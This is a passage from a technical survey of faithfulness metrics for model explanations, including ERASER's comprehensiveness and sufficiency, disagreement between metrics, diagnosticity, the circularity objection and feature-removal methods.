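The published formula starts the sum at step zero and divides by six. For comprehensiveness, step zero removes no tokens and so adds nothing to the sum, giving 1.52 ÷ 6, or about 0.25. DeYoung and colleagues define the average for sufficiency "analogously". Taken literally, step zero then keeps no tokens, and the result is 1.03 ÷ 6, or about 0.17. Averaging only the other five cut-offs would give 0.30 for comprehensiveness and 0.12 for sufficiency from the same data. Scores from two papers are therefore hard to compare unless both publish their code.

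The averages depend mostly on the top of the ranking, because the highest-scored token is in all five rationales and the order of the tokens in the lower half has no effect. The method takes only about a dozen runs of the model for a text of any length, whereas removing each token in turn would take 774 runs for an average film review.

### One feature out of two

Averaging over cut-offs does not change what each removal measures. For example, suppose a review contains the words "brilliant" and "moving", and the rationale is "brilliant". Two versions of a model output 1 for a positive review and 0 otherwise. The first outputs 1 if a review contains at least one of these words, and the second outputs 1 only if it contains both.

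| Model | Full text | Without "brilliant" | "Brilliant" alone | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 (worst) | 0 (best) |
| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 (best) | 1 (worst) |

Within each model, the two words have the same role, so a rationale containing only one of them is half of the right answer. But each measure gives that rationale the best possible score in one model and the worst in the other.

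The OR model is a case of redundancy, where each of several features is enough for the output. Deleting "brilliant" changes nothing because "moving" remains. DeYoung and colleagues write that low comprehensiveness suggests the rationale was not influential. That conclusion would be wrong here, since the model would have relied on "brilliant" if "moving" had been absent. *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (2021) offers a better way to interpret the zero score, treating a factor as necessary to the extent that it covers all the possible routes to an outcome. The OR model has two routes to a positive verdict, and the rationale covers one.

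The AND model is a case of interaction, where the effect of one feature depends on another. Deleting either word eliminates the prediction, so a rationale containing only "brilliant" gets a perfect comprehensiveness score, even though "brilliant" could not have produced the prediction alone. ERASER presents comprehensiveness as a test of whether the rationale includes all the features needed for the prediction, but this rationale omits one, and only the sufficiency score reveals the omission.

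Both measures are therefore worth reporting. Good sufficiency with poor comprehensiveness suggests that the model has more evidence elsewhere in the text, and the opposite pattern suggests that the rationale works only in combination with other words. Adding "moving" to the rationale gives it perfect scores on both measures in both models. But a real network can combine hundreds of tokens in both ways at once, and the two scores can't separate these effects.

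Trying several cut-offs does not solve this problem either. *Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt et al., 2024) uses the example of a model with four features, which outputs 0.7 if x1 and x2 are both present, plus 0.3 if x3 and x4 are both present. The natural ranking puts x1 and x2 first because their pair adds more to the output. If the features are removed in the order x1, x2, x3, x4, the output after each step is 0.7, 0.7, 1 and 1 below its starting value of 1, an average drop of 0.85. With the order x1, x3, x2, x4, the drops are 0.7, 1, 1 and 1, an average of 0.925. Edin and colleagues tried every order and found that this is the highest possible comprehensiveness. This order ranks x3 above x2, even though x1 and x2 are interchangeable, and it scores higher because removing x2 right after x1 does not lower the output any further.

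*On the Limits of Sufficient Explanations* (2026) analyses another weakness of sufficiency. In logic, a rationale is sufficient if the prediction would stay the same whatever else the text contained. Evaluators usually check only the case where everything else is deleted, which the paper proves is a weaker requirement. Sometimes this check is uninformative. For example, if a filter that blocks any message containing a banned word lets a message through, no deletion can make it block that message, so even an empty rationale counts as sufficient. Similarly, if a film-review classifier labels an empty text positive, many rationales for positive reviews can have good sufficiency whatever words they contain.

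### What ERASER measured

ERASER combines these measures with seven datasets in which people have marked the evidence for each answer. The texts range from sentence pairs of about 16 tokens (e-SNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another) to clinical trial reports of nearly 4,800 tokens (Evidence Inference). The other five datasets cover film reviews, factual claims to check against sources (FEVER), yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia passages (BoolQ), a reading test (MultiRC) and commonsense questions (CoS-E). ERASER uses the marked passages to measure agreement with people, and they affect comprehensiveness and sufficiency only by helping to set k.

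DeYoung and colleagues trained one model per dataset and applied three attribution methods to it, along with random scores averaged over ten runs. These are the AOPC versions of the measures for attention, LIME and the random baseline:

| Dataset | Comp., attention | Comp., LIME | Comp., random | Suff., attention | Suff., LIME | Suff., random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence Inference | −0.002 | 0.006 | −0.001 | −0.023 | −0.128 | −0.026 |
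| BoolQ | 0.010 | 0.028 | 0.000 | 0.022 | −0.154 | 0.005 |
| Movies | 0.129 | 0.187 | 0.058 | 0.097 | 0.093 | 0.330 |
| FEVER | 0.037 | 0.212 | 0.034 | 0.122 | 0.014 | 0.122 |
| MultiRC | 0.036 | 0.213 | 0.029 | 0.052 | −0.079 | 0.081 |
| CoS-E | 0.080 | 0.223 | 0.072 | 0.217 | 0.143 | 0.224 |
| e-SNLI | 0.105 | 0.437 | 0.081 | 0.583 | 0.389 | 0.487 |

LIME beats attention on both measures in every row. On FEVER, attention does barely better than random scores, and on e-SNLI the model's confidence drops more when it is given only attention's top words than when it is given only random ones. This is fairly strong evidence that attention was a poor guide to what affected these models' outputs, but weaker evidence that LIME is faithful in general. LIME computes its scores by deleting words, which gives it an advantage in a test that also deletes words.

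On film reviews, attention agreed with people better than LIME did but scored worse on comprehensiveness. The two criteria do not always conflict. On e-SNLI, LIME did better on both, with an agreement score of 0.513 against 0.395 for attention, and it also did better on FEVER.

The random baseline also helps identify rows that provide little evidence about which method is better. On Evidence Inference and BoolQ, random scores give a comprehensiveness of about zero, and the other methods do barely better. The models for these two datasets performed poorly, and DeYoung and colleagues observe that weak models tend to show only marginal differences between methods.

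Comparisons between rows are much harder to justify. LIME's comprehensiveness is 0.437 on e-SNLI and 0.187 on Movies, but the two rows differ in the model, the task and the length of the texts, so the table doesn't show that LIME describes the e-SNLI model more accurately.

### What ERASER claimed

DeYoung and colleagues acknowledged the limits of their measures, so it would be unfair to blame them for every later use. They wrote that "how best to measure rationale faithfulness is an open question", called their measures simple, and invited others to find better ones. They said they included the random baseline because the scores depend on the underlying model. They preferred to call their leaderboard a "results board" because they didn't want to privilege any one measure.

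Their own experiments were also more careful than many that followed. Every comparison of comprehensiveness or sufficiency was between attribution methods on the same model. The paper does compare different architectures, but these first extract a snippet and then predict from the snippet alone. DeYoung and colleagues regarded such models as faithful by construction and reported only their accuracy and their agreement with people. (Jacovi and Goldberg would object to this exemption.)

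However, DeYoung and colleagues presented ERASER as a benchmark for *models*. The paper's full title refers to evaluating "rationalized NLP models", and in the introduction they wrote that the benchmark permits comparison between models that provide rationales. They also compared ERASER with GLUE, where developers compete for the highest score. A reader could reasonably conclude that a model with higher comprehensiveness is more interpretable. DeYoung and colleagues neither argued for that conclusion nor warned against it, though their remark that the scores depend on the model should have made readers doubt it.

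### Later papers change the definitions

Anyone who compares published scores should first check the formulas, because later papers often use the same names for different quantities.

- *Hybrid Attribution Priors for Explainable and Robust Model Training* (2025) divides the fall in probability by the original probability. If the probability drops from 0.6 to 0.3, comprehensiveness is 0.3 in ERASER and 0.5 here.
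- *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) ignores probabilities and looks at whether the predicted class changes. Its comprehensiveness is the share of cases in which removing the rationale changes the prediction, and its sufficiency is the share in which the rationale alone preserves it. Higher is therefore better for both. A fall from 0.998 to 0.610 counts for nothing, since the prediction is still positive.
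- *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) tracks the probability of the correct label, where ERASER tracks the class that the model predicted. The two differ whenever the model is wrong. Removing the words that misled it should then *raise* the probability of the correct label, so a good rationale gets a negative comprehensiveness. The paper also describes sufficiency in words as the effect of removing the top tokens, although its formula keeps them.

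Edin and colleagues make a subtler change by defining sufficiency as the average fall in the model's output when the evaluator removes features one at a time, starting with the lowest-scored. They credit this definition to DeYoung and colleagues. It is related to ERASER's definition, because removing the lowest-scored features leaves the highest-scored ones. But Edin and colleagues average over every possible cut-off, including the one where no features are left, while ERASER never keeps more than half of the tokens.

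The difference can be large. In one example, a model adds up four features, all present, with weights 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4. Removing them from the smallest weight upward lowers the output by 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 and 1, so this version of sufficiency, the average drop, is 0.5. If we instead keep the top half, as in ERASER's largest rationale, the output falls from 1 to 0.7 and sufficiency is 0.3. The attribution is correct in both cases, but neither score is the ideal zero.

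*Gender Bias in Explainability* (2025) points out that deleting words can produce text unlike anything the model saw in training. It describes "soft" versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which instead blank out part of each token's numerical representation, depending on the token's score. *Disagreeing Rationales* (2026), a study of hate-speech detection, uses both the original and the soft versions.

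### The measures in recent research

Researchers still use both measures to decide which method or model is better. Conti, Parafita and Brando (2025) use them in *CID* to argue that their new attribution method is more faithful than LIME and SHAP on two medical datasets. They replace each removed feature with its average value, which is a natural choice for tabular patient data. However, the paper reports comprehensiveness scores as high as 1.8 for its heart-disease data. The formula as printed averages differences between probabilities, so it cannot produce a score above 1.

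Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Go Breaking My LLM*, apply the measures to modern language models. They wanted to know whether pruning, which makes a model smaller by removing some of its layers, also makes it harder to explain. They removed up to 16 attention layers from each of five models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, and computed LIME and SHAP scores on eight datasets. Their cut-offs were the top 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 per cent of tokens, so their averages are not directly comparable with ERASER's. They chose comprehensiveness and sufficiency partly because of *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (2022), which preferred the pair to four other measures for their cost and their ability to pick out the more faithful explanation. (Other measures can still rank the same explanations differently. Sarpong and Commey describe the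 existing ways of measuring faithfulness as inequivalent.)

Tropeano and colleagues conclude that pruning often makes explanations less faithful and can do so without reducing accuracy. The most striking case is Llama-3 on BoolQ, where removing one layer left accuracy at 82% but lowered LIME's comprehensiveness from 0.384 to 0.088 and worsened its sufficiency from 0.127 to 0.349. With four layers removed, the scores were close to their original values, at 0.342 and 0.125.

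In ERASER, DeYoung and colleagues held the model fixed and changed the attribution method, whereas this comparison keeps the method fixed and changes the model. The lower scores might mean that LIME described the pruned model less accurately, but they might also mean that the pruned model used its input differently or was less confident. Tropeano and colleagues note that a drop in confidence tends to lower both scores. The Mistral results show how much changing the model can matter. With 16 layers removed, its accuracy on the yes-or-no questions in BoolQ fell from 84% to 50%, no better than chance. Comprehensiveness fell from 0.344 to −0.003, which looks like a failure of the explanation, but sufficiency fell from 0.145 to 0.053, which counts as an improvement.

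## Why faithfulness metrics rank the same explanations differently

Faithfulness metrics can also disagree about explanations of a single output from an unchanged model. In *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, Chan, Kong and Liang used four methods to explain why a network classified the line "A cop story that understands the medium amazingly well" as positive: LIME, gradients, integrated gradients and word omission, which scores each word by how far the probability falls when it alone is deleted. The sufficiency metric ranked word omission first and LIME last. LIME ranked first and word omission last on another metric, the fraction of words that had to be deleted, starting with the highest-scored, before the predicted class changed.

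Faithfulness metrics rank the same explanations differently either because they measure the same property poorly or because they measure different properties. If they measure the same property, researchers can improve a noisy metric or average it with others, but an average of metrics that measure different properties has no clear meaning.

### One model, three winners

Shanklin and colleagues call two metrics *rank-non-equivalent* if, for at least one model output, the metrics rank two explanations in opposite orders. They prove that this holds for every pair among comprehensiveness, sufficiency and infidelity. An attribution can be used to predict how much the model's score will change when the input is perturbed. Infidelity is the average squared error of that prediction, so lower is better.

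The proof uses a model with four features. With all of them present the score is 20 points, and dividing every score by 20 turns it into a probability. Each rationale contains two features:

| Rationale | Score with it alone | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Score without it | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features 1 and 2 | 1 | 19 | 6 | 14 |
| Features 2 and 3 | 7 | 13 | 5 | 15 |
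| Features 3 and 4 | 6 | 14 | 1 | 19 |

Sufficiency ranks features 2 and 3 above features 3 and 4 because the first pair alone keeps 7 points and the second keeps 6. Comprehensiveness reverses the order because removing features 3 and 4 leaves 1 point, while removing features 2 and 3 leaves 5.

Infidelity ranks yet another explanation first. Suppose the disturbance removes one feature at a time, and the score falls by 12, 3, 2 or 1 points, depending on the feature. An attribution that assigns each feature its own drop has an infidelity of zero. Its top two features are 1 and 2, the pair that does worst on both of the other metrics.

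Comprehensiveness and sufficiency can disagree here because the features interact. Removing feature 1 from the full input lowers the output by 12 points, yet features 1 and 2 by themselves contribute only one point. If a model simply adds up one number per feature, the two metrics cannot disagree at a given cut-off. The more a rationale contributes to the total, the less the other features do, so the rationale whose removal lowers the output most also loses the least when kept alone. A reversal between the two metrics is therefore partly due to the model.

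The example was built to produce reversals, so it proves that they can happen and says nothing about how often they do.

### The choices inside a metric

Shanklin and colleagues describe each metric by three choices, which together they call a faithfulness specification. Someone has to decide which altered inputs to compare with the original, what response from the model counts in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results into one number. They rewrite eight existing metrics in this form, including these six:

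| Metric | Altered inputs | What counts in favour | How results are combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | Rationale removed | The score falls | One comparison |
| Sufficiency | Only the rationale kept | The score stays high | One comparison |
| AOPC | More and more top features overwritten | The score falls | Average |
| Prediction gap on important features (PGI) | Top features disturbed at random | The score changes in either direction | Average |
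| Infidelity | Disturbances drawn from a chosen distribution | The change matches the forecast | Average squared error |
| Faithfulness correlation | Random sets of features replaced | Larger falls go with larger summed attributions | Correlation |

Comprehensiveness and AOPC differ only in the inputs they compare, but PGI also differs from comprehensiveness in how it scores changes in the predicted probability. PGI counts a rise as much as a fall, so a rationale with negative comprehensiveness, such as "slow" in a positive review, can still score well on PGI.

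The last two rows can conflict even if they use the same altered inputs. In the earlier four-feature model, with one feature removed at a time, an attribution of 24, 6, 4 and 2 is exactly double the true falls, so its correlation with them is a perfect 1. Its infidelity is 39.5. Another attribution, 2, 1, 4 and 3, gets the order badly wrong and has a correlation of about −0.36, but its infidelity is lower, at 28. The first attribution is the better choice for finding out which features matter most, though the second is better for predicting the size of each change, judged by infidelity.

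### Faithfulness as an incomplete requirement

Shanklin and colleagues conclude that faithfulness is "incompletely specified". Everyone they discuss agrees that a faithful explanation must be accurate about the model's behaviour. But only a definite claim can be accurate, and a list of scores or a highlighted phrase doesn't state one. If someone highlights "brilliant" and "moving", they might mean that the model would have been less confident without these words, which comprehensiveness tests, or that these words alone would have been enough for the prediction, which sufficiency tests. An attribution is even more ambiguous, since its numbers could be predictions of how much the output would change, a ranking, or just a way of picking the top few features.

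On this view, an evaluator should first decide what claim the explanation is meant to express, given its use, and then choose a metric that tests that claim, rather than look for one correct metric.

Shanklin and colleagues use as their case study the notice that American creditors must send to rejected applicants. The official commentary on the rule requires the stated reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". Nair and colleagues, researchers at Wells Fargo, proposed a way to choose those reasons. Their procedure groups related inputs into factors, such as credit history, and compares the applicant with an approved reference profile. It then divides the difference between the two scores among the factors, as SHAP does, and reports the factors with the largest shares. Shanklin and colleagues show that this is equivalent to choosing the notice that scores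 highest on a variant of faithfulness correlation.

They then ask which parts of this metric they can justify in this setting. The reference profile is easier to justify than the rest. A notice should explain why the bank refused the loan instead of approving it, and should help applicants qualify next time, so the reference should be someone who only just qualified. One of the two example methods in the official commentary uses such a benchmark, the average among applicants at or slightly above the passing score. The procedure also allows such a reference, but Nair and colleagues illustrated it with a favourable profile at the 75th percentile of each input.

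Interactions between factors are harder to handle. Suppose a short credit history and high use of existing credit raise an applicant's risk score by 4, but only when they occur together. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The procedure splits the joint effect, giving 2 to each factor, so a notice with room for two reasons lists missed payments and inquiries. But correcting either of the interacting factors alone would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either listed factor. If the bank had the applicant's credit use wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

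Shanklin and colleagues point out that ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone fails in the opposite case, where *either* of two bad factors is enough to trigger a penalty. If both are bad, correcting one changes nothing, so neither factor gets any credit for a penalty the applicant did incur. The purpose of the notice therefore narrows the choice of reference but does not settle how to treat interactions. The framework gives only modest help in choosing between metrics, though it does show what a bank would have to defend.

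### Could the metrics be noisy indicators of one quantity?

Shanklin and colleagues argue that faithfulness metrics disagree because they define different quantities. They base this on the finding that their rewritten versions reproduce each metric's rankings exactly. They therefore reject the more optimistic view that all the metrics measure one quantity imperfectly and disagree only because of measurement error.

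That argument seems hasty, because different formulas could still indicate the same property, faithfulness. A mercury thermometer measures the length of a column and an electronic one measures electrical resistance, but both indicate temperature, and we know this partly because their readings move together. Whether faithfulness metrics usually agree is an empirical question. The argument that an explanation doesn't determine its own claim is stronger because it would hold even if they did.

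In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) studied these differences in ranking with methods psychologists use to check the reliability of tests. They trained a network to sort small colour photographs into ten classes, with 86% accuracy on new images, and explained its outputs with four attribution methods and an edge detector that did not use the network. They scored the explanations with two kinds of metric. One was AOPC, with pixels removed in order from most to least important or the reverse. The other was the correlation between the pixels' attributions and the effect of changing each pixel alone.

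One of their checks asks whether a metric ranks the methods in the same order on every image. It uses Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

A value of 1 means the ranking is the same on every image, and 0 means the rankings agree no more than random ones would. Another check correlates the scores that different metrics give to the same explanations. Tomsett and colleagues concluded that the metrics could be unreliable on individual images, that implementation details could significantly affect the scores, and that the metrics did not measure the same notion of faithfulness.

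The last finding most strongly undermines the idea that the metrics measure a single quantity. Inconsistency between images is weaker evidence against it, because a method could be more faithful on some images than on others, as Jacovi and Goldberg expected. But that inconsistency makes a good average score a poor guide to whether we should trust the method on the next image. *Enhancing Post-Hoc Explanation Benchmark Reliability for Image Classification* (2023) tries to make the rankings more consistent by changing how the networks are trained. Even if this works, it does not help someone who has to explain an existing network.

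Barr, Fatsi and colleagues (2023), in *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics*, looked for agreement on tabular data. They compared three metrics on five datasets:

- PGI, with the most important features disturbed by random noise.
- Ablation, which disturbs features in order of importance and tracks how much the model's performance suffers.
- Bottleneck distance, which treats each method's explanations for a whole dataset as a shape and measures how far it is from the shapes produced by the other methods. The method closest to the rest wins.

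The first test compared explanations whose correct ranking was known. It used a logistic regression, which computes its logit by adding up the inputs times fixed coefficients, so each input times its coefficient was taken as the true attribution. A growing share of these attributions was then shuffled between cases, which should make a good metric fall steadily. Only ablation fell steadily. Bottleneck distance barely changed until more than half of the attributions were shuffled, and PGI did not move consistently in one direction.

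Barr and colleagues report "little consensus" on the full set of explanations, which come from three attribution methods with four baselines each. But in their list of the top three explanations for each dataset, PGI and ablation have the same three, in the same order, on all five datasets. All the disagreement in that list comes from bottleneck distance, which is a poor measure of faithfulness because it gives better scores to explanations that resemble the others. Barr and colleagues acknowledge that if most of the candidates are bad, it will probably select a bad one.

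PGI's rankings also change with its settings. Barr and colleagues used integrated gradients to explain a network on a dataset of spam emails, and compared baselines while varying the number of features they disturbed. With up to 11 features disturbed, PGI ranked the baseline drawn from the opposite class first. From 12 to 41, it ranked a sample of the training data first, and beyond that, the median of each feature. At one fixed number of features, PGI with bell-shaped noise ranked random scores above the median baseline. No theory determines how many features to disturb, so a researcher could choose a number that favors a particular baseline.

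More recent comparisons find more agreement, at least among some metrics. *DocXEval* (2026), a benchmark for models that interpret documents, reports strong correlations between the rankings given by AOPC, sufficiency and three other faithfulness metrics. Infidelity and monotonicity, which checks whether the output rises steadily as more important features are added, correlated with none of the others. AOPC and sufficiency test different claims and can conflict, but they may have agreed here because the features in these models did not interact enough to make their rankings differ.

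The measured agreement between metrics also depends on whether results are pooled across datasets and models. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) introduces a metric that builds a simple predictor from a method's attributions and measures how well it reproduces the model's outputs. The new metric's rank correlation with infidelity was 0.120 across all datasets and models together, but 0.433 within a single dataset, model and data split. The second figure matters more to someone choosing a method for one model and one dataset. Pooling can also exaggerate agreement. The new metric's correlation with another metric, faithfulness correlation, was 0.628 when pooled and 0.452 within these groups.

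The same paper proposes a second number that measures how closely any simple sum of contributions could reproduce the model. A poor score can mean either that the attribution is bad or that no list of separate contributions could have described this model well, and none of the metrics in the table above can distinguish the two.

Metrics that remove or disturb the top features often rank methods similarly, but metrics that test the attribution scores themselves may rank them differently. This is roughly what one would expect if the metrics tested different claims that tend to be true together. The results don't fit the view that all the metrics measure one quantity, or the view that they measure unrelated things.

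### Telling an explanation from random scores

One could also try to find out which metric is best. Chan and colleagues propose *diagnosticity*, the probability that a metric gives the better score to the more faithful of two explanations. To estimate it, they needed pairs in which they knew which explanation was more faithful, so they produced one with LIME, word omission, gradients or integrated gradients, and the other by giving every word a random score between 0 and 1. They made 8,000 pairs for each of three datasets and two kinds of network: BERT, which computes each word's representation from the whole text, and a convolutional network, which looks at a few neighbouring words at a time.

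| Metric | BERT | Convolutional network | Average model runs per text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 76.7% | 75.5% | 5 |
| Sufficiency | 73.6% | 75.1% | 5 |
| Monotonicity | 73.3% | 74.9% | 87 |
| Correlation of importance with output | 66.9% | 71.0% | 87 |
| Fraction of words deleted before the class changes | 67.6% | 64.0% | 39 |
| Whether deleting the top word changes the class | 8.1% | 10.5% | 1 |

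Chan and colleagues recommend comprehensiveness and sufficiency. The case for them depends largely on their needing less computation, since monotonicity is within half a point of sufficiency on both networks. The figures in the last row, 8.1% and 10.5%, are low because deleting one word rarely changes the predicted class, so most pairs are tied, and a tie counts as a failure. They do not mean that the metric favours random scores.

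Estimating a metric's diagnosticity requires pairs of explanations in which one is more faithful than the other. "A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods" calls this requirement "a paradox", because nobody can guarantee that one explanation is more faithful while the measurement of faithfulness is still in dispute. The paper instead assumes that an explanation from a method that consults the model is very likely to be more faithful than one from a method that doesn't. It also proves that if this assumption is wrong with probability at most ε, the estimate of diagnosticity is off by no more than ε.

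The proof is of limited use because nobody has measured ε. If the random scores were actually more faithful in 20% of the pairs, a perfect metric would favour the attribution method in 80%, and comprehensiveness, at 76.7%, would be close to perfect. If the attribution methods were always more faithful, the same 76.7% would mean that comprehensiveness was wrong in nearly a quarter of the pairs. We also can't safely assume that ε is tiny for every method. Samek and colleagues found that gradients did worse than a random order on one collection of images, although that finding itself relies on a removal test.

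Random scores are also easy to tell apart from real explanations, so a metric that separates LIME from noise may not separate LIME from SHAP, which is the kind of comparison researchers mostly use these metrics for. LIME and word omission, two of the methods that supplied the "faithful" explanations, also work by deleting words, as all six metrics do. Chan and colleagues suggest repeating the study on a transparent model, such as a linear regression, where the right explanation would be known. Until then, their results are a good reason to avoid the last metric in the table, but they give fairly weak support for trusting the first.

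### Predicting the size and direction of an effect

In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) compared attributions with the effects of changing a model's internal features. They studied GPT-2 Small, an early language model, using a sparse autoencoder. This second network describes the model's internal activity in terms of 32,768 features, only a few of which are active at once. They trained a linear classifier, or probe, to predict from these features whether a film review was positive, and used SHAP to score each feature's contribution to the probe's output. Then they increased one feature at a time inside GPT-2 and measured how much this shifted the model towards "wonderful" and away from "awful" as the next word.

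They did this for 116 features and calculated two rank correlations for each scoring method. The first ignores the sign and measures whether features with larger scores had larger effects. The second keeps the sign and measures whether the scores predict which way the model shifted.

| Scores from the linear probe | Size of effect | Direction of effect |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP, averaged over sentences | 0.256 | −0.054 |
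| The probe's own weights | 0.096 | 0.410 |

SHAP predicted the size of the effects moderately well but did not predict their direction at all, while the weights did the reverse. Which set of scores is more faithful depends on whether one wants to know how much a feature matters or which way it pushes the output. Shanklin and colleagues describe this kind of reversal, in which the only change is which response counts in an explanation's favour.

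The result is weaker evidence against SHAP than it appears. For a linear probe, a feature's SHAP value on one sentence is its weight times the gap between its activation there and its average activation in a background sample. Xie and Al-Moubayed averaged these values over many sentences. But the sentences and the background came from random splits of the same dataset, so the average gap should be close to zero and its sign is mostly chance. The sign of the averaged SHAP value is then mostly chance too, whatever the sign of the weight. We should therefore expect the averaged values to have a correlation near zero with the direction of the effect, however good SHAP is on single sentences. In a separate test, the researchers switched features off and scored each sentence by itself. SHAP's correlation with the direction was 0.135 in that test, which is still weak but better than the −0.158 for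 the averaged values.

SHAP also explained the probe, while the researchers measured the effects of interventions on GPT-2. If the probe relies on a feature that GPT-2 hardly uses, a correct attribution would fail the test. The study covers one small model and one task. When the researchers sampled 20 features at a time with different random seeds, none of the correlations remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

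When the probe was a small neural network, SHAP, integrated gradients and a simpler gradient method correlated with each other at 0.42 to 0.80. But none correlated above 0.28 with the size of the effects, and none significantly predicted their direction. Methods can agree because they share assumptions, and the same is presumably true of metrics. A high correlation between AOPC and sufficiency is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if the two metrics worked in unrelated ways.

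Xie and Al-Moubayed also made edits whose effect on sentiment they knew in advance. When they added a positive or negative clause to a neutral sentence, SHAP scored 0.792 at separating the features that had changed from those that had not, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When they deleted a sentence's only sentiment word, the score was 0.520. They suggest that a deletion changes many features slightly, so no single feature stands out.

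### The circularity objection

Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, ask why anyone should use LIME if comprehensiveness measures how good an explanation is, since one could search directly for the explanation with the highest comprehensiveness. They raise the same question about every metric that needs only the model, the input and the explanation. Ordinary benchmarks hide the answer key from the system being tested, but these metrics have no answer key, so an attribution method can calculate its own score before it returns an explanation.

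For some metrics, finding the explanation with the best score is trivial because an existing method already makes the same calculation as the metric. Word omission, for example, scores each word by the effect of deleting it. A metric that correlates a method's scores with the effects of deleting each word must therefore give word omission a perfect 1. That score doesn't show that word omission reveals anything special about the model.

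Finding a word ranking that scores well on comprehensiveness and sufficiency takes more work. Zhou and Shah look for the ranking with the largest difference between the two measures. They try every word in first place, keep the 100 best partial rankings, extend each by one word, and repeat. They applied this to a classifier of film-review sentences with an average of 19 words. Their versions of both measures average over every possible number of words removed or kept, so the scores are not comparable with those in ERASER.

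| Method | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Search | 0.740 | 0.020 |
| LIME | 0.682 | 0.033 |
| SHAP | 0.612 | 0.034 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.525 | 0.044 |
| Word omission | 0.509 | 0.040 |
| Gradients | 0.327 | 0.108 |
| Random | 0.218 | 0.212 |

The objection is a dilemma. If the metric *defines* faithfulness, the search is the best method by definition, and comparing LIME with SHAP only shows which approximates it better. If the metric is only evidence of faithfulness, a high score may show only that a method works like the metric. LIME scores best among the existing methods in this table, as it did in ERASER. That could be because it is more faithful, or because it deletes words to build its explanations, as the metric does to score them.

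Others have used this kind of favouritism to argue against particular metrics, and Zhou and Shah cite *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* (2022), by Ju and colleagues, as an example. *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (2024), a large comparison of methods and metrics, also links disagreement between faithfulness metrics to the mechanisms used to compute and evaluate an explanation. In one of its comparisons, the ranks that different metrics gave to occlusion, the image counterpart of word omission, were never significantly less scattered than random ranks. Zhou and Shah add that, for any attribution method, one can invent a metric on which it scores best, such as closeness to that method's own output.

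Zhou and Shah accept the first half of the dilemma and use the search. They report that optimizing a ranking for one metric mostly did not make it useless for anything else. The searched explanations also did well on average on several other metrics, and there was no strong evidence that they exploited quirks of the model. The explanations were also competitive in tests where the researchers knew the right answer.

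The last of these findings matters most, because the other metrics that Zhou and Shah describe also delete words or put them back, so doing well on them is not independent confirmation. Tests with known answers are independent, and they suggest that removal scores contain some information about what the model uses. But the method is only "competitive" on those tests, whereas it wins clearly on comprehensiveness and sufficiency in the table above. If those two metrics were the same thing as faithfulness, the method should win just as clearly when the answers are known.

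On the evidence so far, we think a better reply is to stop expecting one metric to serve for every claim. A metric is not circular when it tests exactly what the explanation claims. In Edin and colleagues' example with two pairs of features, the ranking with the highest comprehensiveness starts with one feature from each pair, x1 and then x3. This ranking is right for someone who wants to bring the output down by removing as few features as possible, since removing those two reduces it to zero. But it is wrong as a ranking of how much each feature contributed, because x2 is half of the larger pair and should rank above x3.

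## What happens to a model when features are removed

There is no standard way to remove a word from a sentence or a patch from a photograph. The model still needs some input in the feature's place, and its output depends partly on the replacement. A removal test therefore measures the model's response to one particular altered input. That response may have little to do with why the model gave its original output.

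### Ways to remove a feature

Evaluators of text classifiers have at least five options:

- Deletion: the word disappears and the remaining words close up.
- Mask token: a placeholder that stands for a hidden word takes the word's position.
- Zero vector: the word keeps its position, but zeros replace its numerical representation.
- Attention mask: the word stays in the input, but the network's other positions cannot draw on it.
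- Sampled replacement: a language model proposes words for the gap, and the evaluator averages the classifier's outputs over the proposals.

To remove part of an image, evaluators paint it black, give it random colours or the average colour, blur it, or have another network fill it in. All of these methods can mislead. A black patch can look like a dark object, a blurred patch still shows the rough colours, and a realistic fill can restore the evidence the evaluator meant to remove.

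Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, compared the five options for text. They trained BERT and the closely related RoBERTa with ten random seeds on two tasks: judging the sentiment of film-review sentences, and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They then removed 20, 50 or 80 per cent of the tokens at random. They removed the same tokens for every option, so any difference in accuracy came from what took their place.

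Removing features with mask tokens or attention masks reduced accuracy the least. On the sentiment task, BERT's accuracy was up to 10.45 points lower with zero vectors than with mask tokens. On the same task, RoBERTa's accuracy was up to 4.72 points lower with deletion, the method ERASER uses, than with attention masks.

Sampled replacements were regularly more than 10 points worse than the best option, although they are meant to look natural. Hase and colleagues treat lower accuracy as a sign that an input is further from the training data. This is doubtful for sampled words, which can introduce misleading evidence. If the language model replaces "brilliant" with "dull" in "a brilliant film", the result is an ordinary phrase, but a classifier that correctly labels it negative may be marked wrong because the original label was positive.

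### Lost information or a strange input

An off-distribution input, such as a text with most of its words missing, is unlike the inputs the model was trained on. When the output drops on such an input, the cause may be the loss of information the model needed or the strangeness of the input.

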